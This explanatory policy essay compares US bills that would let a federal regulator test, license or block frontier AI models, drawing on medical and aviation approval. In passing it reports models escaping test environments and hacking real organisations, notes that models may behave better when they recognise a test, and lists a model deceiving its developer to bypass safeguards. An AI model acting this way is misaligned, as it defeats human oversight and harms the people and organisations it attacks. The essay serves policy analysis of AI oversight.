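Approving models is the strongest of the three federal roles because the agency judges the model itself, rather than accrediting the people who test it, and can keep the model off the market.

If the law requires approval, a developer must wait until the agency says yes, so an overworked agency can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. If the agency only has the power to block a release, the developer can go ahead unless the agency objects. Congress had proposals of both kinds in December 2026.

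### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
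| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | A model needs approval | Models must meet standards set by the government |
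| Default | Release, unless the government blocks it | No release without approval | Release if the model meets the standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, which replaced a ban on new state rules about catastrophic AI risk with a federal minimum. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to hire a licensed verifier.

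A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order lasted 90 days, and the Secretary needed a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. The regulator had 180 days to write the main rules, and developers' largest duties began after a year.

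The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using only 5 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model.

Schiff announced the **MONITOR** bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would license advanced models and is the only one of the three bills that would require approval for every release. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and for a law that binds every company.

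The **SAFE** draft goes furthest in regulating what companies do internally. Government evaluators would test a frontier model before the developer used it internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' November outline promised civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

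Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately after enactment, but most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, or in September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027. All of these proposals lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The Democrats who take control of Congress that month could reintroduce them.

Lawmakers have also worked on narrower proposals. In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft that combined a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

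### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is unusual because it would apply inside the company, possibly long before any customer saw the model.

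Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to its own advantage. AI companies could do this in two ways.

Large developers could support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A review that costs $20 million takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 40% if it earns $50 million. There is some precedent for this suspicion, since OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But the concern applies much less to the July FRONTIER Act, which put its heaviest duties only on the largest developers, than to a licence that every developer needed on the same terms.

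The companies could also ask for regulation but propose weak rules. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making in public since June.

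Neither kind of self-interest proves a rule is bad. Lawmakers can check who pays under a bill and whom it exempts without settling what Amodei or Sacks really wants.

### What approval rests on in medicine and aviation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for a stated condition, dose and group of patients. The manufacturer has to show in well-controlled trials that the medicine works for that condition. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them. Doctors may prescribe the medicine for other conditions, but the manufacturer may not advertise those uses.

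The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design within limits on weight, speed and altitude. Under its guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by flying, because the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

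Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The method depends on knowing those rates and on the failures being independent.

Both agencies therefore have a defined use to judge, an accepted way to test it, and reports of harm that let them correct a wrong decision.

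### The Boeing 737 MAX

Approval can still fail. The FAA lacks the staff to do all of its own checking, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of it. On the 737 MAX, employees paid by Boeing checked parts of the plane's design for the FAA.

The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so the calculation for two independent sensors did not apply. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail in one step from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA staff did not know of the change. False sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

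A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

Independent AI verifiers would not be the developer's employees, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement. But under the U.S. House of Representatives' July *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer would still hire them, and they would propose their own benchmarks and methods when they applied for a licence. The SAFE draft avoids this by using government evaluators. It would need many more of them than NIST's testing centre can afford now, and a staff shortage led the FAA to delegate.

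The change to the tail also has a counterpart in AI, since a developer may give a model new tools or train it further after the evaluator has finished. An approval should therefore specify the exact version it covers and which changes cancel it. The July bill left the regulator to define a "substantial modification", and that definition would matter a great deal for the largest developers.

### Does a general-purpose model fit?

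A general-purpose model does not meet the condition of having a defined use, because the same model can draft a hospital's emails, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Its developer could not give a complete list of its uses, and no agency could test them all.

A bill can get around this by defining the harm instead. The July FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come through help with weapons, through crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or through escape from control. Evaluators can at least begin to test for those risks, but an approval based on them would not show whether the hospital's assistant leaks records.

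The definition required the damage to come from a single incident, so a model that helped with 30 separate hacks costing $100 million each would not meet it, even though the damage would total $3 billion.

The July bill's criterion is harder to apply. Under it, a developer's precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier who estimates 0.1% will accept the model and one who estimates 5% will reject it, and no existing test can show which estimate is right. The rule also becomes more lenient as a model becomes more useful. With $200 billion in benefits, the model would pass even if the probability were almost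 20%.

There is also no accepted test, and this is a bigger problem for some dangers than for others. Evaluators can have a model attack a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. It is harder to show that a model would help a novice make a virus, and harder still to show that it would never evade its developer's control, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluators also can't calculate the risk as engineers do for aircraft, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

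AI developers could meet the duty to report harm sooner than any other condition. The July bill listed the events to report, including stolen model weights, loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to bypass safeguards. Congress could impose this duty without creating an approval system, and the reports would help a later regulator learn which tests predict such events.

### The suspension of June 2026

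In June 2026, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, even though it had no licensing law to rely on. It used export controls, which it imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the same month, rules out a mandatory licence in its section on testing.

Export controls restrict what an American company may supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Congress did not write them to decide whether a product is safe for an American bank to use. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review.

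CAISI seems to have tested the model beforehand. But NIST has listed no assessment of a leading American model since that month, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result persuaded the officials, or which one. Anthropic had released newer versions of both models by November.

The episode partly supports each side. The government can take a hosted model offline quickly, which undercuts the claim that only prior approval can stop a dangerous one. But it acted without a published threshold, so a competitor could not know what result would lead to the same action. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licence as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach.

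The July FRONTIER Act would have required an emergency order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The bill also made such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not have used export controls in such cases. These limits protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but if Congress defines the risk too narrowly, officials who see a danger outside the definition have fewer ways to act. Hashim made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft.

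### Would approval prevent the harm?

The case for approval starts from the claim that a model could help cause severe harm. In summer 2026, models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. These incidents show that models can cause damage nobody intended, but not that a catastrophe is likely. A coalition that includes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited them in a September letter asking the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

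But those models escaped during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. This is the best argument for the parts of the SAFE draft and Amodei's outline that cover internal use. If the incidents are the reason to require approval, the check should come before the developer gives a model access to real networks.

Supporters also argue that the harm cannot be undone. This is true of a released virus and of downloaded model weights, but less true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as the June suspension showed. Approval before release is therefore much easier to defend for open-weight models than for hosted ones. For hosted models, a fast emergency order may achieve most of what approval would, but only if someone notices the danger before the damage is done.

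Private incentives can favor releasing a model too early even when no one behaves badly. Suppose a developer would lose $6 billion by delaying a model for two months to fix a fault that carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, so the delay is worth it. But a company worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and it saves money by releasing on time. Liability, as in the SAFE draft, makes the company count more of the harm, but only up to the amount that would bankrupt it.

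Some Republicans see less need for new law. At a House hearing in early December, they complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. Better enforcement would help against people who use AI to commit crimes, but it would help less when a model hacks a company by itself, because the main federal hacking law depends on what a person knew or intended.

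### What approval would cost

Any review delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and an unreliable test also blocks some safe models. Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 models, including updates, and 50 are too dangerous to release. If its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, it will stop 40 dangerous models, miss 10 and block 95 safe ones. That is more than two safe models blocked for each dangerous one. If half of those 40 dangerous models learned to behave safely during tests, the agency would block almost five safe models for each dangerous one it stopped.

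Researchers could measure these error rates, at least roughly, by hiding known faults in models and seeing who finds them. Someone would still have to decide how many needless delays are worth preventing one disaster, which depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much risk the public will accept.

An understaffed agency would cause long queues under the MONITOR Act and might let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicted that the July bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office".

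The effect on competition with China depends on the length of the review. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. The FDA's standard target for reviewing a new medicine is ten months. If American models waited that long and the Chinese lag stayed the same, customers could get a Chinese model of equal ability about two months before the American one. A 30-day review would leave American models about seven months ahead. An American agency also could not stop people abroad from downloading a Chinese model's weights, so domestic approval could at most delay the dangers posed by criminals anywhere in the world.

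Political misuse is the hardest drawback to measure. The administration had earlier removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI, so the June suspension may have been politically motivated. But OpenAI's model was also delayed, which is evidence against officials having singled out Anthropic. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the motive was political.

A statute could reduce the danger by requiring a published criterion, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. It could not remove it, because judges often defer to the government on classified evidence, and much of the evidence about hacking will be classified. Rejecting licensing out of distrust of the present administration would still leave officials able to stop a model through export controls, with fewer safeguards than the July FRONTIER Act contained.
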